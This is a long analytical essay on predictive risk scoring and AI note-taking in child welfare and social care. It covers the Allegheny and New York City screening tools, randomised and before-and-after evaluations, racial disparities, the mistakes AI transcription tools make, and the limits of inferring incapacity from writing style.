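This is weak evidence against using notes in general, because the method discards so much of the text. Before the analysis, the researchers removed very common words, which usually include "no" and "not", so a note that there were "no safety concerns" could look much like a note that there were some. A modern language model could process the whole sentence and might do better. But it would still be predicting the court's decision, and caseworkers use the notes as evidence when they recommend that decision, so an accurate model might only have learned which way the caseworker was leaning.

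*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* describes problems that better software would not solve. A family's situation changes during a case, as parents learn new skills, lose jobs or find somewhere to live, so a score from any one date soon becomes outdated. The agency also causes some of the strain. Parents in the notes struggled to fit supervised visits, classes and appointments around full-time work, and one mother was still waiting to hear from a domestic violence service she was supposed to attend. A model could easily count her missing sessions as evidence against her.

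Agencies also create some of the signs that a model might learn from. Courts in several states have ordered the same services for every family, including psychological evaluations, so an evaluation in one of these families' files is weak evidence about the parent's mental health. Parents who refuse one may get a record of poor cooperation, which at least one risk assessment counts as a predictor of harm. The study therefore advises against using notes to predict maltreatment and suggests using them to examine how the agency works. This advice seems right for scores that decide which families to investigate. It less clearly applies to software that helps a caseworker find an overlooked report in a long file, provided the caseworker then reads the report.

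### Why writing style cannot show incapacity

Dementia changes how people use language. For the ADReSS challenge (2020), Saturnino Luz and colleagues gave research teams recordings and transcripts of 156 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, describing the same picture. One of the best entries classified 43 of the 48 test cases correctly, or about 90 percent. If a system had 90 percent sensitivity and specificity and 5 percent of the people it checked had dementia, about a third of its flags would be correct. Performance would probably be worse in ordinary chats, where people write about different things and may use autocorrect, dictation or an AI system.

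Even a diagnosis of dementia would not settle whether someone has legal capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. A woman with dementia may therefore be unable to manage her investments but able to decide where to live. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they cannot, and an unwise choice does not prove incapacity.

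Writing style reveals almost nothing about which decision the writer faces, what anyone has explained to them, or how they would do with simpler words and more time. Simple or rambling prose can come from little schooling, a second language, tiredness or lifelong habit. In the Nun Study, David Snowdon and colleagues (1996) examined autobiographies that 93 nuns had written at an average age of 22. Those who had packed fewer ideas into their sentences did worse on cognitive tests about six decades later. Their style was a statistical sign of later impairment, but they already wrote that way when they were young and capable of choosing a religious life.

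What a person writes about a decision can be relevant to whether they can make it, even though their writing style is not. If a man asks a chatbot to help him sell his house and cannot say, after several explanations, that he would have to move out, that is a reason to assess him. A marked change from how he wrote last year is also a better sign than a difference from how other people write. Either could justify explaining the decision more simply or suggesting that he see a doctor, but not treating him as unable to decide.

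Messages about a vulnerable person often come from someone else. Weilnhammer and colleagues framed about a quarter of their messages as reports from a relative or another observer, partly because people with marked confusion are unlikely to start such a conversation themselves. A daughter who reports that her father is forgetting his medicines may be the first to notice a real problem, or she may want control of his money, and a model that has only her account cannot distinguish the two cases.

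### False entries by note-taking tools

Software can also put false evidence into a record before anyone draws inferences from it. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of AI tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' meetings. Parker (2026) writes for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people they support, but mistakes could have serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

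According to *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, a report on the study by the British Association of Social Workers, the researchers consulted 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. One had used a tool whose summary "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had not mentioned suicide. The social worker noticed the error before it went into the case note. The case shows that such errors happen, but because interviewees chose what to recount, the interviews cannot show how often they happen or how many busier readers missed.

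If the sentence had stayed in, the next caseworker would have had no reason to doubt it. In a parent's file, it might have been treated as evidence of a risk to the children. A model trained on the files would have learned from it as if the client had said it.

Summaries can also omit evidence. Social Work Today describes a study of long-term care records from an English local authority, in which some models consistently understated women's health needs compared with men's. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared much more often in the summaries about men. The study's author, Sam Rickman, gave the models pairs of records that were identical except for the person's gender, so the difference came from the models. A social worker who checks a summary may well notice a claim that the client never made, but a missing need is harder to notice, especially weeks later, when most colleagues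 will read only the summary.

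## How child-welfare screening tools are built and what critics object to

Child-welfare screening tools usually use coded records, such as the dates of past referrals and jail stays, rather than written notes. The best known is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of neglect to investigate.

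### One referral, step by step

Suppose Marcus lives in Allegheny County, and a neighbour calls the hotline to report that Marcus's two-year-old plays outside in winter without a coat. Since the caseworker's visit, his partner's 17-year-old son, who was once on juvenile probation, has moved in.

State staff first classify the report. If it alleged abuse as state law defines it, the county would have to investigate. A missing coat is at most neglect, so the county can decide whether to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the next steps. A hotline worker, called a screener, reads the allegation and looks up the family in a county database that links child-welfare files with records from the courts, the jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool, which draws on the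 same records, including those of Marcus's earlier investigation. The tool does not use race as a variable.

For each child in the home, a model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit led by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes one version of the model as a logistic regression, in which each recorded fact has a weight that changes the odds of removal by a fixed proportion. For example, if a past jail stay multiplied the odds by 1.5, it would raise a 10 percent probability to about 14 percent and a 40 percent probability to 50 percent.

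The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. To set the scale, the developers ranked the children in their test data, from referrals between 2010 and 2014, and divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means a child's probability would have been in the top 5 percent of that ranking. According to the ACLU, fewer than half of the children with the top score enter foster care, though the score is easy to misread as near-certainty.

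Suppose Marcus's daughter scores 9 and the 17-year-old scores 18. The screener doesn't see both numbers. The tool takes the highest score in the household and applies these rules:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score is 18 or more, and at least one child is under 16 | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor agrees to screen out |
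| Highest score is 12 or less, and every child is at least 7 | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Screen out, though staff can investigate without special approval |
| Any other | The highest score | None |

Marcus's family falls under the high-risk rule because of the boy's score and the girl's age, and neither child would have triggered it alone. If the boy had not moved in, the screener would have seen a 9 and used their own judgment.

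The low-risk rule has changed more than once. When it began in November 2018, it covered only households where the highest score was below 10 and every child was over 11, and it applied to about 4 percent of referrals. The county widened it to the version in the table in October 2019. Neither the ACLU nor Rittenhouse and colleagues give more recent criteria. Accounts differ on whether a 16-year-old counts for the high-risk rule.

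If the supervisor does not override the default, an investigator visits Marcus at home. The investigator works in a different office and never sees the score.

The county had good reasons to want such a tool. Before 2016, screeners could look at the same records but had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners almost never found out what happened to a family after a screening decision, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. Erin Dalton, director of the county's human services department, said in a 2022 Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

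### Why the tool predicts removal

The first version of the tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether the hotline would get another call about the child. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, explain why the developers dropped the second prediction. Parents fighting over custody often report each other repeatedly, so children in these disputes got high scores whether or not they were in danger. The predictions also reproduced any prejudice among callers. Removal usually requires a court order, so it is more closely connected to serious harm.

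Foster care placement is a proxy for harm. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. Another county summary says, more accurately, that the tool predicts foster care placement. Some children suffer harm that no court learns about. Courts remove others who would have been safe at home, or whose parents needed help that nobody offered.

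Another objection, which the ACLU raises only in passing, is that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions. Suppose two children are equally neglected, but only one has a grandmother who can move in and help. A court is more likely to remove the other child, so a model trained on removals will rate that child as higher risk. If caseworkers are quicker to seek removal in some neighbourhoods, the model's scores will reflect that too. Its predictions may then look accurate because the agency keeps behaving as it did before.

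Two of the tool's builders, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, co-wrote the 2026 study and declare an interest in a company that sells data analysis. They and Rittenhouse concede that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to change how often this happens, because the people who decide on removal do not see the score. Comparing removals before and after 2016 can therefore still show whether screening improved.

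This is a fair defence of the before-and-after comparison, but not of the score itself, which can carry a constant bias against a particular family as easily as a changing one. The separation between offices weakens the worry that a high score leads directly to a removal, which then seems to prove the score right. But the score still affects who is investigated, and the county can rarely remove a child it has not investigated.

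The prediction also fits the screener's decision poorly. The screener needs to know how likely a child is to be harmed without a visit, but the tool estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home if someone does visit.

### How design choices become policy

The ACLU's team obtained anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, along with the model's weights and three months of real scores from early 2021. They retrained the model without certain kinds of data and compared different ways of presenting its scores. They argue that developers make policy when they settle questions that look technical, because the answers affect which families the county investigates. The developers had called one cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

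Showing only the highest score in a household is one such choice. The developers built the scale so that about 15 percent of the children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of at least one score that high. The true figure is lower because siblings share many of the same records, but a larger family still has more chances to reach 18. In the audit's data, the high-risk rule would have covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households, a gap that the number of children did not explain.

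The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, but screeners see one result for the whole household. When the ACLU's team measured accuracy by household, the tool sometimes ranked families less accurately and raised more false alarms.

There is a case for using the highest score, because county staff had to assess every child on a referral even before the tool existed, and the child in most danger may not be the one the caller mentioned. Using the maximum makes staff less likely to miss that child, but it also causes more false alarms. If the tool showed all the scores, rather than just the words "High Risk Protocol", a screener could see a 9 for Marcus's daughter and an 18 for the boy, and ask whether his time on probation has anything to do with a toddler's coat.

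The audit also criticises "ever-in" variables, which record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. A jail stay counts even without a conviction. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, counts even if the person never used it. A family with private insurance and a private therapist leaves no such record. At least one benefits variable applied to 97 percent of the Black households in the data and 80 percent of the others, and a parent cannot do anything later to remove it.

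When the auditors retrained the model without the ever-in variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. They conclude that these records burden families for very little gain in accuracy, which seems right. But the result also suggests that removing them would change less than critics might hope, since other variables evidently contain much of the same information. In the largest households, removing them narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The better reason to drop them may be that a parent's score could then improve when their circumstances improve.

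### Records of disability and mental illness

The version the ACLU audited used three variables from the county's public behavioural-health services, which mostly treat mental illness and addiction. The variables were whether the child had ever used these services, whether the alleged perpetrator had, and how long ago a parent last used them. Other versions have included particular diagnoses, some of which count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

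The auditors measured the effect by comparing people whose records were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's history of treatment. Those with the history scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points could raise a child's score from 15, where the screener is free to decide whether to investigate, to 18, where investigation is the default.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. According to the ACLU, the county's general position is that it should "make decisions based on as much information as possible" and that the tool is more accurate and transparent than the methods it replaced. Also in 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool for possible civil rights violations.

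A parent's illness can affect a child's safety. Someone with severe depression, for example, may struggle to feed a toddler or get out of bed. But these variables measure treatment, so they can raise the score of a parent who sought help and miss one who is just as ill but has told nobody. Accuracy is also a weak reason to keep the behavioural-health data, because removing it hardly affected the AUC. And if parents knew that seeing a public therapist could count against them, some would stay away, and Marcus already tells his doctor less than he used to.

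### The cost ratio behind the default

The high-risk rule implies a judgment about how many fruitless investigations are worth carrying out to find one family from which a court would remove a child. That number could be calculated from the removal rate at a score of 18, using the same formula as for ovarian surgery. Even without that rate, two other figures limit what the number could be.

Fewer than half of the children who score 20 enter foster care. If the scores rank children correctly, the rate at 18 is even lower, so the ratio must be above 1. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that 9.2 percent of the neglect referrals that the county investigated led to a removal within three months. The rate for referrals that score 18 is probably higher, because they should be riskier than average and two years allow more time for removals, so the ratio is probably below about 10. If the true rate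 were 25 percent, the ratio would be 3.

The county's default therefore seems to treat a missed removal case as between 1 and 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. That ratio may be lower than people expect of a child-protection agency. At a ratio of 20, the threshold would be 4.8 percent, and the county would have to investigate even an average neglect referral by default, because 5.4 percent of all neglect referrals led to a removal within three months.

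But screeners can also investigate families who score below 18. The county screened in 44 percent of neglect referrals between 2010 and 2019, a larger share than the high-risk rule would have covered in the audit's data. Its staff may have been applying a higher ratio than the default does, or they may have known things about those families that were not in the records.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Suppose 20 percent of the families just above the line would lose a child to foster care, which gives a ratio of 4. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that an investigation can also help a family without a removal, such as by arranging services at home. If investigations helped another 20 percent of the families this way, the ratio would fall to 1.5. If instead a quarter of the removals were mistakes, only 15 percent of the investigations would have been worthwhile,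 and the ratio would rise to almost 6. People who accept the same cut-off could therefore disagree widely about how cautious it is, because they count false alarms differently.

### Tools that agencies dropped

Illinois tried Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida non-profit Eckerd. The state ended the trial in December 2017 after two young children died within a month of each other. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis report that the tool had rated neither child as high risk and that officials blamed errors in the data. Government databases contain misspelt names and old addresses, and software can attach one person's records to someone else.

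Two deaths cannot show how often a tool fails, since even a good one will miss some children. David Jackson and Gary Marx reported in the *Chicago Tribune* in 2017 that the Illinois tool had also given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or injury. Those probabilities were almost certainly poorly calibrated, and caseworkers could not have treated so many children as emergencies. Eckerd said that repeat abuse had fallen from 7.9 to 5.5 percent over three years of using the tool, but there was no comparison group, so the fall could have had other causes.

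Oregon stopped using its screening tool in 2022 after concerns that it would disproportionately affect Black families. California gave up its tool after a three-year pilot that began in 2016. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. Los Angeles County nevertheless began its own pilot in 2021 and said in 2024 that it would keep the tool, having found no increase in bias.

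### New York City's hidden score

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive tool since 2018, but few parents or lawyers had heard of it before The Markup obtained the agency's internal audit. The agency uses it at a later stage than Allegheny uses its tool, after an investigation has opened, to help choose 200 or 300 cases a month for extra review. A senior specialist may then tell the investigators to interview more relatives, call a teacher or consult the agency's lawyers.

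The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child suffered severe harm. Some variables are obvious, such as earlier injuries to a child. Others include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls the agency has received about the child.

A developer may have to choose between predicting a child's removal from home and predicting severe harm. Removal is more common, but it partly reflects the agency's own decisions. Severe harm depends less on those decisions and is closer to what the agency wants to prevent, but it is much rarer, so predicting it produces many false alarms. According to the internal audit, the tool's predictions about the cases it selects "are more likely to be incorrect than correct".

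The audit also found that the tool identified past cases of harm more accurately than the agency's old criteria, such as whether the child was under one or the caretaker had misused drugs. Low precision can be acceptable if the agency uses the tool only to allocate a fixed number of reviews, because it would otherwise choose cases less well. But better selection does not show that the reviews help anyone. Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson, said that the agency had not studied their effect on the outcome of cases and that an experiment was not feasible. The claim about feasibility is hard to accept, because Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar score, and an agency that can review only a few hundred cases a month could choose by lottery among those near the cut-off.

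Old false alarms can also raise a parent's new score through some of the variables. Calls to the agency count towards the score, so someone with a grudge can make a parent look more dangerous by phoning. Jasmine Mitchell, a singer and student in Brooklyn, told The Markup that the agency had investigated her twice and found nothing, but "I'm still in the database." She blames one report on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a business partner.

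Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the agency now has six algorithms. City law requires it to disclose them every year, but the disclosures do not explain in detail what data the algorithms were trained on or how caseworkers use them. The agency has argued that it needs no public oversight because the tools only rank cases and staff make every decision. That argument would be stronger if those staff knew which cases the tool had flagged, but according to The Markup, the agency does not tell caseworkers, families or their lawyers, so nobody outside the review team can question the flag.

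### Should families see their scores?

The ACLU found a similar lack of disclosure in Allegheny County. Many parents do not know that the tool exists, and those who do have no clear way to challenge a score. Screeners cannot explain a score, because the tool does not show them the values behind it. By contrast, Larimer County, Colorado, which had begun testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's, planned to share scores with families if it put the tool into use, the Associated Press reported in 2022.

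Sharing a score with parents could expose the kind of error that Illinois found too late, but they need to see the records behind it as well. A father may notice at once that the jail record in his file belongs to a cousin with the same name, an error that an analyst checking thousands of records may never see. A parent told only that the family scored 20 out of 20 has nothing to correct, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the county is almost certain to take the children.

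Telling families their scores can also do harm. If the agency screened out a referral, disclosing the score would reveal that somebody had reported the family, and an abusive parent might punish a child for it. The agency could wait until an investigation has closed to disclose scores, so that nobody is warned before a visit, and withhold them where disclosure would put someone in danger.

An appeal has to be able to change the score or set it aside. If Marcus shows that the probation record is wrong, the county can delete it and recalculate the score. If the record is right but irrelevant, he needs a person with the authority to set the score aside. If most of the score comes from ever-in variables, he can't improve it even if he understands it perfectly.

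A New York state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, would create legal rights of this kind. It would require agencies to tell people when they have used an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision. It would also require a civil rights audit before an agency starts using such a tool. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that the evidence her organisation receives never mentions these tools. A right to contest a score would therefore be of little use to her clients unless they also had a right to know that the score exists.

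### American money and British caution

The US government wants more of these tools. The Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), published on 28 May, describes competitive grants for state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies. Agencies can spend the money on building models from local data, training staff, setting up governance, consulting communities and evaluating the results. Those that have joined the federal campaign "A Home for Every Child", or signed a letter of intent to join, will get preference.

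The announcement refers to both kinds of error, saying that prediction can keep low-risk families out of the system and bring urgent cases to workers' attention sooner. Another stated hope is that the tools will help provide one foster home for each child in care. That aim fits awkwardly with the others, since the number of spare foster homes does not show whether a particular child is safe. The listed uses for the money include evaluation, which is encouraging, but not telling families their scores or hearing appeals.

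In England, the government has mainly promoted AI for paperwork. On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, non-statutory guidance for services that work with children and adults. The accompanying press release from the Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, describes using AI to transcribe meetings, summarise notes and search complex case histories. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, welcomed the guidance for keeping practitioners' "professional judgement central".

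Earlier advice from the UK government, *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, suggests that children's services with good data and technical skills might forecast future needs, such as the number of care placements, under "robust scrutiny". An error in such a forecast can leave a council short of foster carers or money, which is serious, but it does not place any particular family under suspicion.

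The evidence for predicting individual cases in England is discouraging. Vicky Clayton and colleagues built models with four local authorities to predict outcomes such as a child's case becoming more serious (*Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?*, 2020). None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. Larger datasets and newer methods might improve the results, but these authorities volunteered, so their data were probably not unusually bad.

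Critics still expect councils to be tempted to use predictive tools. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare* (2025) traces British policy since 1998 and argues that authorities increasingly see prediction as a way to direct scarce services to the right children and avoid deaths. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the barrister Baljinder Bath examines the government's support for councils that use such technology and also argues for a pause. When the government asked councils for evidence in March 2026, it admitted in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" about how they used AI.

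Paperwork is also harder to separate from prediction than the English guidance's publicity suggests. Suppose a social worker asks a program to search a ten-year file for anything worrying, and it returns an old arrest and a missed appointment. The program has given no score, but its output determines which facts the social worker reads first. If it does this for every family, it is flagging some of them without a stated threshold or a measured error rate.

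## What changed when child-welfare workers were shown the scores

A score can predict removals well without helping anyone, because workers may ignore it, misread it or already know what it shows. To learn whether it improves decisions, researchers have to compare children whose caseworkers saw a score with similar children whose caseworkers did not. Grimon and Mills made this comparison in one of the largest counties in Colorado, using a lottery to decide which children's scores were shown to caseworkers.

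### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers reviewed the new reports. They heard the caller's account, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the tool's screen also showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest score in the largest type. For the rest, it showed no scores. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again.

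The tool resembled Allegheny's and came from some of the same developers, but it had no default rule. It also did not use the new allegation, so the team always had information that was not reflected in the score. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state rather than the agency's own records, which partly reflect how closely the agency watches a family. They counted six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. Any one visit is weak evidence of maltreatment, since most injured children have not been abused.

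| Kind of visit | Per 100 children, no score shown | Change when teams saw the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

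The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, none of the six results is statistically significant on its own. The reported 21 percent fall in injuries has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

All six kinds of visit became less common, however, and the result is clearer when they are combined. Grimon and Mills put the six on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index", which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams saw the score (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county removed during the trial than for the other children. Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most of the alternatives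 they tried gave similar results. The weakest result came from a simple count of visits of any of these kinds, which fell by 13 percent (*p* = 0.10).

Much of the improvement came from very few children. The worst 1 percent on the index was 47 children, and the published rates imply that about 31 were in the group without scores and about 16 in the group with scores, which was larger. If its rate had matched the other group's, the group with scores would have had roughly 20 more such children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison. Having fewer children in the worst 1 percent is what one would hope to see from a tool meant to prevent severe harm, but a result that depends on about 20 children could look different in another county.

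Two checks make it less likely that the decline was a coincidence. In 11 percent of the cases assigned a score, a fault kept the team from seeing it, and those children did no better than the children in the control group. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so parents had probably not just stopped taking their children to hospital. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but much weaker evidence of how large the reduction was.

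### How the teams chose differently

The teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals whether or not they saw a score, and seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. If the scores helped, they must have helped the teams choose better among families with similar scores.

The lottery allows a direct test of this. Both groups of children faced the same danger on average before anyone made a decision, and screened-out families were not investigated in either group. If the screened-out children later came to less harm in one group, the teams in that group must have been better at recognising who could safely be left alone. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had seen the score (*p* ≈ 0.07). Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a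 score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. The investigators did not normally see the score themselves, and this measure does not depend on hospital records.

The score summarized a family's past, but it helped teams to choose on other grounds. Teams that saw a score wrote more often in their notes about siblings and custody, and about what was new or had changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved teams the work of piecing together the family's history, which left more attention for the current report. Almost all of the benefit was in the half of cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear".

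Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the score worked only by reminding workers to think about the past. If so, a plain list of earlier reports might help as much as the score, and parents could check it more easily. A trial could test this by giving some teams the list and others the score.

The results also bear on whether high scores should trigger an investigation by default, as they do in Allegheny. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no score and about 0.1 above when they had one. A default rule might have protected some of these children when workers couldn't see the scores, but it would have added little once they could.

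A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different pattern. It randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors use scores to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. People made fewer reports about the children afterwards. These supervisors seem to have acted on the score. It is harder to tell whether the children benefited, since removal can do harm, and neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child has left home. The Colorado trial avoids this problem with reports by using hospital records.

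### What the trial can say about Black children

Only 170 of the children in the Colorado trial were Black, or just under 4 percent, and the agency had no record of race for another 29 percent. When teams did not see the scores, they investigated about 69 percent of Black children with below-median scores, compared with 27 percent of other children in that range. When teams saw the scores, this gap of about 43 percentage points almost disappeared.

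Grimon and Mills present this as evidence that the tool corrected an unwarranted suspicion of Black families, and it may have. But some of the groups in the comparison contained as few as 23 children, perhaps from about 14 families. The result also depends on how the analysis treats scores and race. Among all Black children, whatever their score, the gap narrowed by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The low-score result was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance, or in one that added race as recorded by hospitals.

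The evidence on harm is weaker still. The estimated benefit of the score was 0.23 standard deviations greater for Black children than for others, but the 95 percent interval runs from almost 1 standard deviation greater to 0.5 smaller, so the trial cannot show whether Black children gained more than others, gained less or were worse off. This matters because investigating fewer Black children is an improvement only if those no longer investigated were safe.

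Estimates for Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families also suggested smaller gaps in harm, but none was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for all four groups. In the 2026 version, Grimon and Mills explain that their statistical software had mishandled that test, and the joint result is no longer significant.

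### Allegheny before and after the tool

Allegheny is a better place to study race because about half of its referrals involve a Black child. The county did not use random assignment, so Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect referrals from before and after it introduced the tool in August 2016. Their sample of 79,725 referrals ends in September 2019 to keep the pandemic from affecting the results.

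Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved only White children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with similar allegations, family sizes and risk scores, the original gap was 6.4 points, and the tool appears to have cut it by about half. The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, or 1.7 points, although that estimate is less certain.

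This method assumes only that nothing else changed the gap at about the same time. A new training course on racial bias in 2016, for example, could have produced the same result. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could partly check for such changes using abuse reports, which the county must investigate with or without the tool. They could not do the same for screening decisions, because the county has no choice about whether to investigate those reports.

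The gap narrowed most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it shrank by 6 points, or 65 percent. This is probably because investigation is the default for everyone with a high score, which leaves screeners less room to treat White families more leniently. The reduction lasted in this group, but the overall gap partly returned after falling sharply in the tool's first year.

The racial gap in investigations narrowed mostly because the agency investigated fewer Black families, rather than more White ones. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for referrals involving Black children and by less than 1 point for other referrals. This happened even though the default rule favored investigating families with high scores.

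Results from elsewhere suggest that such tools affect groups differently. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted risk scores, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among high-risk children.

### Which errors became rarer?

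Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted misses and false alarms. A miss was a case where screeners closed a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined a false alarm in two ways, as an investigation after which no child entered foster care within six months and as one in which the investigator upheld no allegation. The table gives their results per 1,000 neglect referrals.

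| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| False alarms (no foster care) | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| False alarms (no allegation upheld) | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

The paper calls these figures false negative and false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of all referrals. A false positive rate is normally the share of safe families that the county investigated. For abuse reports that would be 100 percent, since the county investigates all of them, but the paper's figure for White children before the tool was introduced is 94 percent. The figures can't be shares of investigations either. Only about one neglect investigation in eleven led to a removal within three months, so the false positive figure for neglect would be around 90 percent, not the 37 or 43 percent in the paper.

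The difference is important for misses. The useful figure is the share that screeners had closed among referrals that ended in foster care. Few referrals end in foster care at all, so a miss figure of 1.5 percent doesn't show that screeners caught nearly every child in danger.

Rough estimates from the published results show that screeners' miss rate for Black children rose from about 27 to 33 percent after the tool arrived, while the rate for White children fell from about 35 to 24 percent. Before the tool, the county investigated about 508 of every 1,000 referrals involving Black children. Of those investigations, 80 led to foster care and 428 did not, which makes them false alarms by the foster care definition. Screeners missed 30 other referrals that ended in foster care, or 30 of 110 in total. After the tool arrived, they correctly investigated 56 and missed 27, or 27 of 83.

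On this measure, results clearly improved for White children when the tool was introduced and perhaps worsened for Black children. The rise for Black children is uncertain because the estimates are sensitive to small errors in the investigation rates, and the error table may not cover the same years as the screening results. But the calculation shows that far fewer investigations of Black families ended in foster care, which is not apparent from the published table.

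That means fewer mistakes if the county had been removing Black children who would have been safe at home. But the county may also have left other Black children in danger at home, and the table counts those misses only when the child later enters foster care.

The drop in false alarms also depends on how they are defined. False alarms fell by only 4 percent in each racial group when defined as investigations that did not lead to foster care, and by 18 percent when defined as investigations in which the allegation was not upheld. Many investigations evidently confirmed a problem that did not justify taking the child away. But investigators decide which allegations to uphold, so a change in how they decide could also have produced part of the 18 percent drop.

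### Did the tool make families better off?

Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably improved welfare for both Black and White children. Misses and false alarms both became rarer in their totals, so on those figures the conclusion holds however the two errors are weighted. But the changes differed by risk score. False alarms fell and misses hardly changed among families with low and medium scores. Among those with the highest scores, misses fell, but false alarms rose when foster care was the measure.

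The conclusion therefore requires a judgement about how much a needless investigation hurts a high-scoring family compared with a low-scoring one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that low- and medium-scoring families had 30 fewer false alarms, while high-scoring families had 15 more false alarms and 3 fewer misses. If a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms in low- or medium-scoring families, the benefits equal 45 such false alarms avoided. The 15 extra false alarms in high-scoring families would outweigh those benefits only if each was more than three times as harmful.

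Rittenhouse and colleagues did not measure these harms. They argue that high-scoring families may receive useful services even when no child is removed, and that there is no clear reason why an investigation would hurt them more. But many of these families have been investigated before, and another investigation may make them trust the agency even less. A parent with a criminal record may also have more to fear from a visit by an official.

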